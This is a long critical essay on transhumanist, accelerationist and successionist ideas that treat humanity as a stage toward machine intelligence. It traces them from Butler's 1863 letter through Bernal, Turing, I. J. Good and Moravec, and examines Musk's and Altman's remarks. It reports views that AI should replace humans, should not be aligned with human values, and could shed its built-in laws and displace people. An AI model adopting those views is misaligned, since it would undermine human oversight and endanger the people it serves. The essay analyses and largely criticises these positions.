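# Humanity as a stage on the way to machine intelligence: transhumanist and accelerationist thought in Silicon Valley

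## What it means to call humanity a bootloader

Some of the people who build, fund or write about artificial intelligence believe that humans are a stage on the way to machine intelligence. In their view, evolution produced a species clever enough to make thinking machines, and from then on the machines will matter more than the species. The belief is older than the computer. Its holders disagree about whether humans will survive, whether anything of them will carry over into the machines, and whether anyone should be pleased. The best-known expression of the belief today comes from Elon Musk, head of the rocket company SpaceX and founder of the AI company xAI. He calls humanity a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. When he first used the metaphor in 2014, he hoped it was untrue.

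### The program and the metaphor

While a computer is off, its operating system (the main program, such as Windows or Linux, on which everything else runs) is stored on a disk. At power-on the working memory is empty, so the processor needs another program to load the operating system. The processor starts with a few instructions stored permanently on a chip, which initialize the hardware and find the bootloader. The bootloader then copies the core of the operating system into memory and gives it control of the machine. GNU, the free-software project behind a bootloader named GRUB, defines a bootloader as the first program to run and the one that hands control to the operating system. After the handover, the bootloader has nothing left to do. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay on Musk's remark, points out that the bootloader is not necessarily deleted but is no longer active.

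Someone who calls humanity a bootloader is claiming that superintelligence could not have started without humans, that humans are slight compared with it, and that their work ends once control passes permanently to it. The metaphor does not imply extinction, because a bootloader stays on the disk after it has run. Readers can therefore interpret it as saying either that humans will live on comfortably without work or that they will die out.

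The metaphor fits badly in two ways. A bootloader loads an operating system that already exists. Humans would create superintelligence, and would have some say over what it is like and whether it is built at all, so calling them a bootloader assumes that the outcome is already settled. Computers also need their bootloader again at every restart. Musk seems to have had a similar thought about humans remaining useful. In an interview quoted in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, an opinion piece by the philosopher Émile Torres, he suggested that biological intelligence could serve as "a backstop" because silicon circuit boards do poorly out in the elements.

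### The terms

Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an article about an acronym that critics coined for a bundle of Silicon Valley beliefs, counts everything from indefinitely long lives to a sense of echolocation as transhumanist. A person who was enhanced enough would become posthuman, which means a being descended from or made by humans that has moved so far beyond them that it no longer counts as human. The term causes a lot of confusion because it covers both enhanced people and machines that engineers built from nothing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom plainly meant an enhanced person in a 2006 essay on why he wanted to become posthuman. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes a passage from it in which the reader, enhanced rather than replaced,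 has just turned 170 and feels stronger than ever.

The singularity is the predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes change too fast for humans to foresee. Arena describes the mechanism as a loop in which people build a mind slightly better than their own, that mind designs a slightly better one, and so on until the results are far out of human reach. The loop only produces runaway improvement if each step is not much harder than the last, which the essay assumes without arguing for it. A machine takeover doesn't need a singularity, though. The essay also describes a slow version in which AI improves gradually and data centres crowd out carbon-based life.

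Substrate independence is the thesis that a mind depends on the pattern of its processing and not on the material that runs it. The usual argument is that brains are physical objects, so another physical system should be able to do whatever brains do. Expecting machines to outperform people requires only that machines can match what brains accomplish, such as planning, inventing and persuading. Mind uploading, the copying of a person's brain into software, also requires that experience goes along with the pattern and that the copy is still the same person. Those who hope for happy machine successors need machines to have experiences, but they don't need personal identity to carry over. One can consistently accept the thesis about performance and doubt it about experience.

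Accelerationists argue that people should intensify the process that drives capitalism and technology rather than restrain it, but they want quite different things. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks capitalism is uniquely suited to producing an artificial superintelligence and, with it, the end of the human species, according to Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. Left-accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams hope that automation will end scarcity and pay for a universal basic income. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and argues from thermodynamics and markets for building AI as fast as possible.

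### Three claims under one image

People who call humanity a transitional species may be making any of three claims, and the sentences below that illustrate them are invented.

The succession forecast is the prediction that machine intelligence will replace humanity as the dominant intelligence, whether or not that is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everybody dying, and thought that nobody could now stop it. He is one anonymous man whose views are reported secondhand, but he shows that a person can make the forecast without approving of it.

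The merge is the proposal that humans survive by joining with machines, through brain implants, mind uploading or both. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, guessed that humans could either be the bootloader "and then fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out what a successful merge looks like. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so it is better to have a single team whose members care about one another. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk also presents merging with machines as the way to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. A writer in the newsletter Hyperdimensional likewise finds it hard to see how humans keep control of the world without a "fusion of man and machine".

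It is unclear how much a merge would preserve. Altman's examples range from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot, and someone who befriends a chatbot is still fully human. But The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* argues that uploaded minds, with no bodies and no ageing, would differ so much from biological humans that they would form a new species. If so, the merge might preserve some individuals but not the human species.

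Successionism is the normative claim that AI ought to succeed humanity, or that we should accept this gladly, even if humans die out. The reasoning is roughly that AIs will be better than us, so we should step aside and be proud. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel defines successionists as people who think AI is our rightful heir and therefore think it wrong even to align AIs with human values. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes that definition and objects to the word, but usefully distinguishes successionism from the merge. People who want to merge want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, whereas successionists want us to build autonomous machines that displace us like an invasive species on an island.

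*why i am not a successionist* compares two ways one species can replace another. In one, chimp-like ancestors evolved into humans, which few people mourn. In the other, which is hypothetical, chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be excellent creatures, but the chimps would have no descendants. A successionist would care only about the llamas' excellence, while somebody who wants to merge with machines would object that the chimps' line had ended.

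Musk's remarks show that the bootloader image settles little by itself. Arena reprints his 2014 version, which includes the word "unfortunately", and one from April 2025, in which he says only that humanity increasingly appears to be a bootloader. On 5 October 2026 he posted that propagating superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for a bootloader. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a recasting of the old warning and added that he maintains his concerns about AI safety. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reproduces the reaction of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines. The post is more than a forecast, because it treats the machines' spread as good. But Musk does not mention whether any humans would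 still be around by then, so the post alone does not establish full successionism.

### From "will" to "should"

The succession forecast is a descriptive claim, about what is or will be the case, while successionism is a normative claim, about what ought to be. The forecast alone does not justify successionism, just as knowing that every person now alive will die does not lead doctors to conclude that they should hasten death. Any argument from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion also relies on a normative premise. That premise is worth identifying in successionist arguments because the case depends on it.

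Writers on the subject often claim that AI will succeed humanity and that we should welcome this, without explaining how the two claims are connected. *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, for instance, describes the view that the end of humanity's reign is imminent and that we should welcome it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, whom Truthdig quotes, holds that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should "embrace and prepare for it". He also asks why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient, which supplies the missing premise that greater beings ought not to serve lesser ones. If that premise is true, succession would be right even if we could avoid it, so its inevitability adds nothing to the moral case. If the premise is false, inevitability gives us a reason to resign ourselves to succession but not to hasten it. Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research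 firm, says outright that whatever carries the most sentience should be "running the show", which is disputable but is at least a moral premise that could support welcoming succession.

A more tempting argument appeals to purpose, since a bootloader exists for the sake of what it loads. The Arena essay develops this argument with some care. A finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts although nobody designed it, and humanity could be for building superintelligence in the same sense. But the essay then describes a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick that seems a decisive objection to stopping there.

 

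If we learned that aliens had bred humans as food, we would know what humans were for, but hardly anyone would embrace it as the meaning of life. The essay's reply is that building superintelligence is different from being eaten because it is grand in scale, draws on everything people have ever written, and might be good. Only the last of these matters morally, and no fact about what humans are for can settle whether building superintelligence is good.

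The forecast does not justify the merge either. Altman's choice between fading away and merging leaves out a third option, which is not to build the rival. He rules that out by saying that scientific advances eventually happen if the laws of physics permit them. Bostrom adds a condition in his better-known version, the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that all important capabilities that some possible technology could deliver will arrive *if* development efforts do not effectively cease. Opponents want to discuss whether those efforts should cease or slow down. And when the people predicting superintelligence are also building it, their forecast partly describes their own plans.

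Writers can also accept part of the case for machines replacing humanity and still oppose it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on the dangers of AI, opposes building superintelligence in the near future. Yet Truthdig quotes him as willing in principle to sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He does not think we face that choice, and he worries that what replaces us won't be better. David Shapiro, a writer who once believed in replacement, grants in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) that there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, but he still rejects the conclusion that humans should give way.

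### How the currents compare

The table gives the typical answer within each current, though some individuals answer differently. The forecast has its own row because it is often mistaken for a programme.

| Current | Do biological humans survive? | Does anything of us continue? | Should people hasten the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession forecast | Perhaps, without being in charge | Left open | No answer; it is only a prediction |
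| Transhumanism | Usually yes, enhanced or beside posthumans | Yes, the same people or their descendants | Enhancement yes; opinions differ on AI |
| The merge | Perhaps not as a separate species | Yes, if persons survive the joining | Not necessarily; many see it as a defence |
| Land's accelerationism | No | Nothing personal | Yes |
| Effective accelerationism | Left open | Intelligence, in whatever material | Yes, as fast as possible |
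| Business accelerationism | Yes, and richer | The question rarely comes up | Yes, for the sake of growth |
| Successionism | Not necessarily | Perhaps knowledge or values | Often yes; for some, only if the successor is worthy |

The "usually yes" for transhumanists is contentious. Torres distinguishes a coexistence view, on which posthumans and ordinary humans live side by side, from a replacement view, and thinks coexistence would soon collapse because posthumans would find us useless and could use our resources. A transhumanist can consistently reject this prediction about how posthumans would behave. Even Torres, who regards both camps as hostile to the human species, accepts that many people who want a posthuman future object strongly to successionism because they want to be there themselves.

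Most AI safety researchers, who work on preventing advanced AI from causing disasters, reject successionism in Samuel's sense, since they try to align AI with human values and successionists tell them not to. But a good successor is harder to reject than an indifferent or hostile one. According to *why i am not a successionist*, a large fraction of the safety community would endorse replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. This is an impression rather than a count, so it is weak evidence, though Yudkowsky's remarks show that the position has at least one prominent sympathiser.

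Most accelerationists in business argue that faster AI means growth, with more output, cheaper goods and quicker cures, all for human customers. The evidence on their motives is limited. Science and Culture relies on the online encyclopedia Grokipedia for its description of e/acc as a way to "solve existential challenges", but it also quotes Lê's judgement that Land's ideas diverge radically from the accelerationism now in fashion. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them, in a post that The Nation contrasts with his earlier talk of merging. If the succession forecast is right, speeding up AI for the sake of growth also brings the succession closer, even if a founder sincerely wants only growth.

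## Machines as the next stage of evolution, 1863 to 1965

### Butler's successors

Samuel Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He obtained a copy soon after arriving, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on mechanisation and evolution in the nineteenth century. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in which one character defended Darwin's theory and the other opposed it. On 13 June 1863 the same paper printed his letter under the name Cellarius. In the blog post *darwin among the machines*, Rekveld calls the letter the first text he knows of to present technological progress as humans developing their own evolutionary successors.

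In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treats the lever as the common ancestor of all machines and notes that machines have changed much faster than animals. People keep making the useful machines and drop the rest, so human use selects among machines as natural selection does among animals and plants. He also finds a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once broad and flat so that a hot pipe could rest on a table without marking it.

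Butler argues that people keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves because it pays, and that this power will be to machines what intellect is to humans. More and more people also spend their working lives tending machinery. He concludes that machines will become supreme and that only the timing is uncertain. He expects humans to survive and to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. The machines will treat them kindly because they need people to build, feed and repair them. That reason holds only while machines need people, and Butler concedes that machines may one day reproduce by themselves.

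He ends by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. That doesn't follow. People couldn't give up wheat either, but wheat doesn't govern them. Dependence on a thing puts us in its power only if the thing, or somebody who controls it, can deliberately withhold what we need. The machines of 1863 had no purposes, and selecting them for usefulness to humans seems unlikely to produce machines that rule us.

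Butler expanded the letter into three chapters of a novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people have destroyed most of their machines. An Erewhonian scholar makes the case against machines and answers two objections. Machines may not be conscious now, but molluscs aren't very conscious either, and minds evolved from such beginnings. Machines may need people in order to multiply, but red clover needs the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover reproduces. Both replies show that such developments are possible, but not that they will happen. A second scholar argues that machines are extra limbs, so that a man with a spade has a longer forearm, and nothing is replacing us. The novel therefore contains two rival views of machines: the forecast that they will succeed humans, and an early relative of the idea that humans will merge with them.

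About six weeks after the novel was published, Samuel Butler told Darwin in a letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity makes an absurd proposition plausible. His hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler compared God's government in the Bible with the principles observable in nature to argue that both had the same author. In the preface to the second edition, Samuel Butler again denied that he was laughing at Darwin, and in *Letter no. 8361* he assured Darwin that he had intended "no villainy by the machines". Despite these denials, *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023), a study of the mathematician Alan Turing's humour, still describes the piece as a satire of Darwin's theory.

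Butler's disclaimer may not have been entirely sincere. He was writing to a great man whom he feared he had offended, and he had been rewriting the piece on and off since 1863, which suggests it was more than a joke to him. Gonçalves also quotes a book of 1880 in which Butler recalls asking himself why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living. In a preface of 1901, Butler recalled a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view" and led him to a theory of life that he still thought sound. The passage about limbs came from that article. So he seems to have half believed that machines are human limbs, while treating the idea that they will succeed us as a joke. Later writers took up the idea of machines as successors, which he said he had argued for as an example of bad reasoning by analogy.

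### Bernal's brain in a cylinder

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal was mostly serious about his version. *Worldly Devils* (McCray, 2015) describes him as a committed Marxist with great faith in rational thought and radical technology. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal argued that natural evolution is too slow to matter compared with the speed at which people change their surroundings. He argued that selective breeding might produce healthy, long-lived people but would not change the species, and that going further would require operating on the body.

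Bernal offers the details as "a fable". A physiologist breaks his neck and has to choose between losing his body and losing his life. Bernal reasons that a person is alive as long as the brain has fresh blood, and experimenters had already kept a dog's brain alive this way. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, but nerve impulses are electrical, so surgeons could wire the nerves to instruments that send and receive signals. In time the operation could become a normal stage of life. People would spend 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, dancing, writing poetry and making love, and then enter a short rigid cylinder. Inside, the brain would float in fluid while an artificial heart, lung and gut supplied its blood.

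Once a nerve can connect to a machine, it can also connect to another brain. Bernal expected linked brains to merge into compound minds that would outlive their members, because each member would pass its memories to the group before dying. Synthetic parts could then replace the brain cells without interrupting consciousness. The result would keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old life. Although each step preserves somebody, the merge ends in succession, with no human bodies left except perhaps as a curiosity.

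Bernal anticipated the objection that an unaltered person could work the same instruments from outside. He replied that the natural body must become the limiting factor "sooner or later", but he didn't show why. He admitted that because the mind evolved together with the body, the surgery would have unpredictable mental effects, which might "wreck the whole organism".

Bernal did not expect everyone to go into the cylinder. He gave the scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening, and thought humanity might then divide. Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps ten per cent of the population, would transform themselves. The rest would live in comfort, and psychologists would keep them docile without their noticing. If the two kinds had to share a world, the altered would "reduce the numbers of the others" until they were no longer a nuisance. If the altered left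 for space, the Earth could become "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants never learned they were specimens. The split might not come, he thought, because science needs recruits and technicians from the whole population and scientists still feel that they belong with everyone else, but he expected both obstacles to weaken with time. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice of the book, called it "briskly dogmatic", which seems a fair description of its politics.

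Later authors also borrowed from two religious traditions. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and the founding figure of Russian cosmism, taught that humanity's common task was to abolish death by science, resurrect everyone who had ever lived and settle other planets to make room for them. The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held that evolution was moving from matter through life to a layer of thought around the Earth, and finally to an "Omega Point" where minds unite in God. The physicist Frank Tipler combined the two ideas in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), where he argued that computers at the end of time would resurrect the dead in simulation.

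### Turing, Huxley and Good

Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of computing in 1936, knew Butler's novel well. His mother, quoted by Gonçalves, recalled that he was especially fond of it in his late teens and that it "possibly" set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that machines might come to think better than we do, and that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. In another that year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he asked listeners to assume that such machines were possible. He argued that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

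IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* joins Turing's two talks with "And then, he said", which makes his thousand-year estimate seem to apply to the machines' takeover. Turing gave that estimate for machines that outthink us, and said only that they would take control "at some stage". He also gave no reason why the better thinker should end up in charge, even though professors don't usually govern countries.

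Turing's tone is hard to judge. In the second talk he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, and said they would have plenty to do just trying to understand the machines. Gonçalves thinks Turing was joking to mock people who used their cleverness to hold on to power, and that he hoped machines would reduce them to the level of everyone else. Gonçalves may well be right about Turing's motives, but Turing also said that the prospect "can give us anxiety", and he could have joked about the forecast and still believed it.

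The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name, but his version of it had almost nothing to do with machines. In his essay "Transhumanism", in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), he argued that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man". He had in mind better living conditions, education and the exploration of human abilities, which were much smaller changes than those Bernal had envisaged.

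Huxley was also a committed eugenicist who wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who has children. As the first head of UNESCO, he wrote in 1946 that a radical eugenic policy was politically impossible for now, but that the organisation should help make it thinkable. He was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and in 1962 he recommended insemination with sperm from deliberately chosen donors. His eugenics and his transhumanism both followed from his belief that humans were now responsible for the future of evolution. Critics have since cited this connection against transhumanism as a whole.

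The argument about machines that later proved most influential came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he reasoned in these steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
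3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

The third step follows from the first two if designing a machine requires only intellect, but in practice it also requires factories, materials and slow experiments. The fourth step is the loop behind the singularity, and it produces unlimited growth only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, never exceeds 20. The total has a limit whenever each gain is a fixed fraction of the last, but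 it grows without limit if each gain is at least as large as the last. Good didn't prove that real gains would follow the second pattern, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Even if the gains levelled off early, humans would still be behind, because Good defines the first such machine as one that already far surpasses everyone.

People who quote the fifth step often change its meaning by leaving out the proviso. Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, and he wanted it to be humanity's extremely able servant, not its successor. His argument depends on what engineers can design rather than on Darwin, so objections to the evolutionary analogy don't refute it.

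### Evolution without a ladder

Those objections do apply to Butler's scholar, Bernal and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who revived the evolutionary argument in 1988. Natural selection happens when organisms with certain inherited traits leave more surviving offspring than those without them. Which traits help depends on the environment, and the process has no aim. Fish that colonised dark caves lost their eyes, and tapeworms lost their guts, because they did better without them, so neither loss was a step backward. Today's bacteria have been evolving for as long as we have, on a different branch.

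Bernal knew that evolution has no destination. He calls it "only nature's way of achieving a shifting equilibrium with an environment" and remarks that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Yet he also calls normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and mechanical man the true continuation. The fish that stayed in the sea were not failing at anything, and a dead end is a fault only if evolution is supposed to lead somewhere.

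Some biologists defend the idea of evolutionary progress. Huxley, in *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis* (1942), measured it by growing control over the environment and growing independence of it, and thought that this made progress an objective fact. Stephen Jay Gould argued against this tradition in *Full House* (1996). He wrote that life began about as simple as it can be, so variation could spread only towards greater complexity, and that bacteria remained the most common form of life. Richard Dawkins objected that arms races between predators and prey do produce cumulative improvement, at least for a while. He may be right about traits such as sharper teeth and faster legs. But even if Huxley's measure rose throughout the history of life, and machines would score higher on it than we do, we would still have to decide whether their greater control over the environment made the world better.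 Someone who ranked organisms by number would put bacteria first and see little reason to call humans the present stage of evolution. Rekveld likewise doubts that humans hold the supremacy that machines are supposed to inherit.

A second fault in the analogy is that people do the selecting, and people have aims. Butler's and Turing's own versions both show this. For Butler, human use takes the place of natural selection. In 1950 Turing compared teaching a machine with evolution and, as Gonçalves quotes him, matched natural selection with the "judgment of the experimenter". He expected the experimenter to work faster than nature for that reason. Users and experimenters, like dog breeders, can decide to breed something else or to stop, so a company that builds a successor to humanity can't attribute that decision to evolution.

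The best reply is that nobody is really choosing. Rival firms and governments may each build machines that none of them would have built alone, because those that hold back lose. Machine development would then be much more like natural selection, which would strengthen the forecast of succession. But natural selection also produced eyeless fish and tapeworms, and the machines that won this competition might have no merit beyond their ability to win it.

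## Moravec, the extropians and Kurzweil, 1988 to 2005

### Robots as heirs

Hans Moravec spent most of the 1970s trying to build a robot that could cross a room. By 1979 he had one that succeeded three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet, he told Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*. He concluded that his computers were far too weak and that much faster ones were coming. In *Mind Children* (1988), he looked forward to a world in which our "artificial progeny" have taken humanity's place.

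Moravec's argument starts from the fact that people inherit knowledge as well as genes. This knowledge accumulates in brains, libraries and computers, and it changes much faster than DNA. So far it has needed human beings to carry it. Moravec argues that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, knowledge can pass from one machine to the next, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". In *No Loyalty to DNA*, published in *The New Yorker*, Brad Leithauser (1989) wrote that Moravec was in effect asking readers to redraw the tree of life from its roots.

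In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected general-purpose robots as intelligent as reptiles between 2000 and 2010, followed at ten-year intervals by robots that learn like mammals, robots that simulate the world as primates do, and, by 2040, robots that reason like people. They would take over one job after another. Because robots don't buy goods, money would accumulate with the factory owners, and everyone else would be too poor to buy what the factories made. He thought voters would solve this by taxing the robot companies and paying out the proceeds as a pension, while lowering the retirement age "towards birth". Engineers would ensure the companies complied by building the law into the companies' motives.

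Moravec didn't expect the arrangement to last. Companies would move dangerous research into space, where taxes are low, and when a parent company went bankrupt, its space division would carry on with no customers or voters to answer to. People who wanted to turn themselves into robots would have to leave Earth too. He called both groups "Exes" and imagined them redesigning themselves, trading, merging and sometimes eating one another and any humans who had stayed too long on Earth. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he accepted that intelligent machines "could displace us from existence". He advised us to give them every advantage and then "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". He welcomed this succession and proposed that people who wanted to take part merge with the machines.

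Moravec didn't mind this because he saw the robots as our children. He told Platt that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation means the extinction of the previous one. But parents die whether or not they have children, and their children don't usually cause their deaths by outcompeting them. The species also survives the parents' deaths, whereas it would end if robots replaced us. Moravec expected the robots to keep many of our values because we would write their first programs. Yet in his own account the Exes shed their built-in laws, and Darwinian selection determines which of their principles survive. He argued that they would still benefit from behaving decently, since immortal beings with excellent memories would deal only with partners they trusted. That may well keep the peace among Exes, but it gives them little reason to be decent to humans, who have almost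 nothing to trade. The strongest assurance he gave humans was that the Exes would find us interesting as their ancestors and might re-create us in simulation.

Among the reactions Platt collected, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific". When Platt asked about people who didn't want any of this, Moravec said that they would get used to it. He also insisted that nobody would force them, and that they would buy a cleaning robot, then upgrade to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious. Even if each purchase is voluntary, a person who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed to the end of the species.

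### Moving a mind into a machine

In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), Moravec proposed mind uploading as a way to keep up with the machines. A patient lies awake while a robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that imitates it. The surgeon feeds the program the same inputs as the neurons and checks that the outputs match. Tiny relays then let the patient switch between the neurons and the program by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently, removes the neurons and moves to the next clump, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. In Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an adaptation of *Mind Children*, the surgeon works down through the brain in layers, then withdraws its hand, and the abandoned body dies. Joe Strout, in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (1994), called the procedure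 a neat idea with complications that "boggle the mind".

Moravec replaces the brain gradually so that there is no obvious moment at which the patient dies. But pressing the button can't show whether the patient's conscious experience survives. A patient can report a difference only if some signal in the brain differs, and the surgeon has adjusted the program until none does. The patient would therefore report no difference even if conscious experience were fading. The philosopher John Searle described such a case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that somebody whose experience had half faded, but who rationally and sincerely insisted that it was as vivid as ever, would be out of touch with their own mind in a way that we have no reason to believe possible. His argument makes Searle's case seem strange but doesn't rule it out.

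Even if the computer is conscious, it might not be the patient, so Moravec needs a theory of what a person is. He prefers pattern identity, the view that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and the rest is "mere jelly". The alternative, which he calls body identity, is that a person is a particular body, and destroying the body kills the person. Pattern identity goes further than substrate independence because it implies that a machine could have the patient's own mind, not just a similar one.

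Copying is a problem for this theory. Suppose a machine scans a man named Smith, takes him apart and sends his pattern to two receivers, each of which builds a Smith. If having the pattern is enough to be Smith, then both are Smith. But one of them can go to Paris while the other stays at home, so they are two people, and two people can't both be identical to one man. Mind Matters (2025) uses a version with three Smiths and considers whether the transhumanist could respond by admitting that Smith died and only his memories live on. Smith might then have no good reason to go through with the procedure.

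Moravec had anticipated the objection. He compares a person to a message. "I am not jelly" is one message however many books contain it, and only a significantly altered sentence is a second one. Likewise, two fresh copies of Smith are one person, and they become two people as their experiences diverge. On this view, destroying one copy the instant it arrives kills nobody, but destroying one after a year is murder. Moravec admits that when one person becomes two is about as unclear as when a fetus becomes a person.

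The reply is consistent, but only because it treats a person as something like a novel, which survives as long as one copy does. People who fear death usually fear losing the copy they are. If somebody pointed a gun at you, a perfect duplicate of you in the next room would be little comfort. Moravec calls this reaction an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when everyone had one copy. He may be right, but comparing people to messages doesn't show it, because the dispute is about whether people are like messages.

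The philosopher Derek Parfit had already offered a better solution in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He agreed that the two duplicates can't both be the original person, but argued that what matters in survival is that someone later has the right kind of connection to your memories, character and plans, rather than strict identity. Having two such successors is therefore not as bad as having none. A believer in uploading can accept this and drop pattern identity. But then there may be no deep fact about whether Smith himself wakes up in the machine, and Smith probably signed up because he thought there was such a fact.

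In Moravec's picture of life after the transfer, you would think a thousand times faster, edit out boredom, and swap memories with other minds until you remembered mostly other people's experiences. This creates a further problem, because if a person is a pattern and the pattern dissolves, uploading only postpones the person's end. John Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes a 1993 article in which Moravec conceded that such a mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human", and adds drily that this disposes of pattern identity.

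Other critics doubt that a mind could survive the move to a machine. According to *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, human consciousness depends on a human body and a human social life, so a mind in a robot might be conscious without being recognisably human. Bernal had a similar worry about his brains in cylinders. A good enough artificial body might answer this objection. A critic in The New Atlantis holds instead that consciousness belongs to the soul, and compares uploading to a voodoo priest imprisoning a soul in a doll. Better robotics could not answer that objection, but it will persuade only people who already believe in souls.

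### How much computer is a brain?

Moravec also tried to work out when the machines would be ready. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million fibres. Each fibre reports an edge or a movement in its patch of the image about ten times a second, and a computer needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. With computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, the calculation is:

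- Retina: 1,000,000 fibres × 10 reports a second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The multiplier from retina to brain is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. In 1989 he wrote that the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume, and chose 10,000 as a compromise. That gave a tenth of his later figure of 100 trillion operations a second, or 100 million MIPS. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his estimates had risen from one trillion to ten trillion and then to 100 trillion. He also seems to have underestimated the retina's area, which he described as less than a square centimetre. Anatomists put it at about 11 square centimetres. Even if the retina is only half as thick as he said, the brain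 then has about 5,500 times its volume, and the estimate falls to roughly 5.5 million MIPS.

These errors matter less than one would expect, because Moravec was using the figure to predict a date. If computing power per dollar doubles every one to two years, an eighteenfold mistake moves the date by only four to eight years. A more serious problem is that the retina may not be a fair sample of the brain. The calculation covers only edge and motion detection, and it assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain devoted to language or planning does the same kind of work at the same rate. Moravec conceded that his figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He was counting on efficient programs that reproduce what thousands of neurons do together, and nobody had such programs for most of what the brain does.

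Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was worth about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, or one-thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, so if the brain estimate had been ten times higher, Moravec could have supposed one three-hundredth just as easily.

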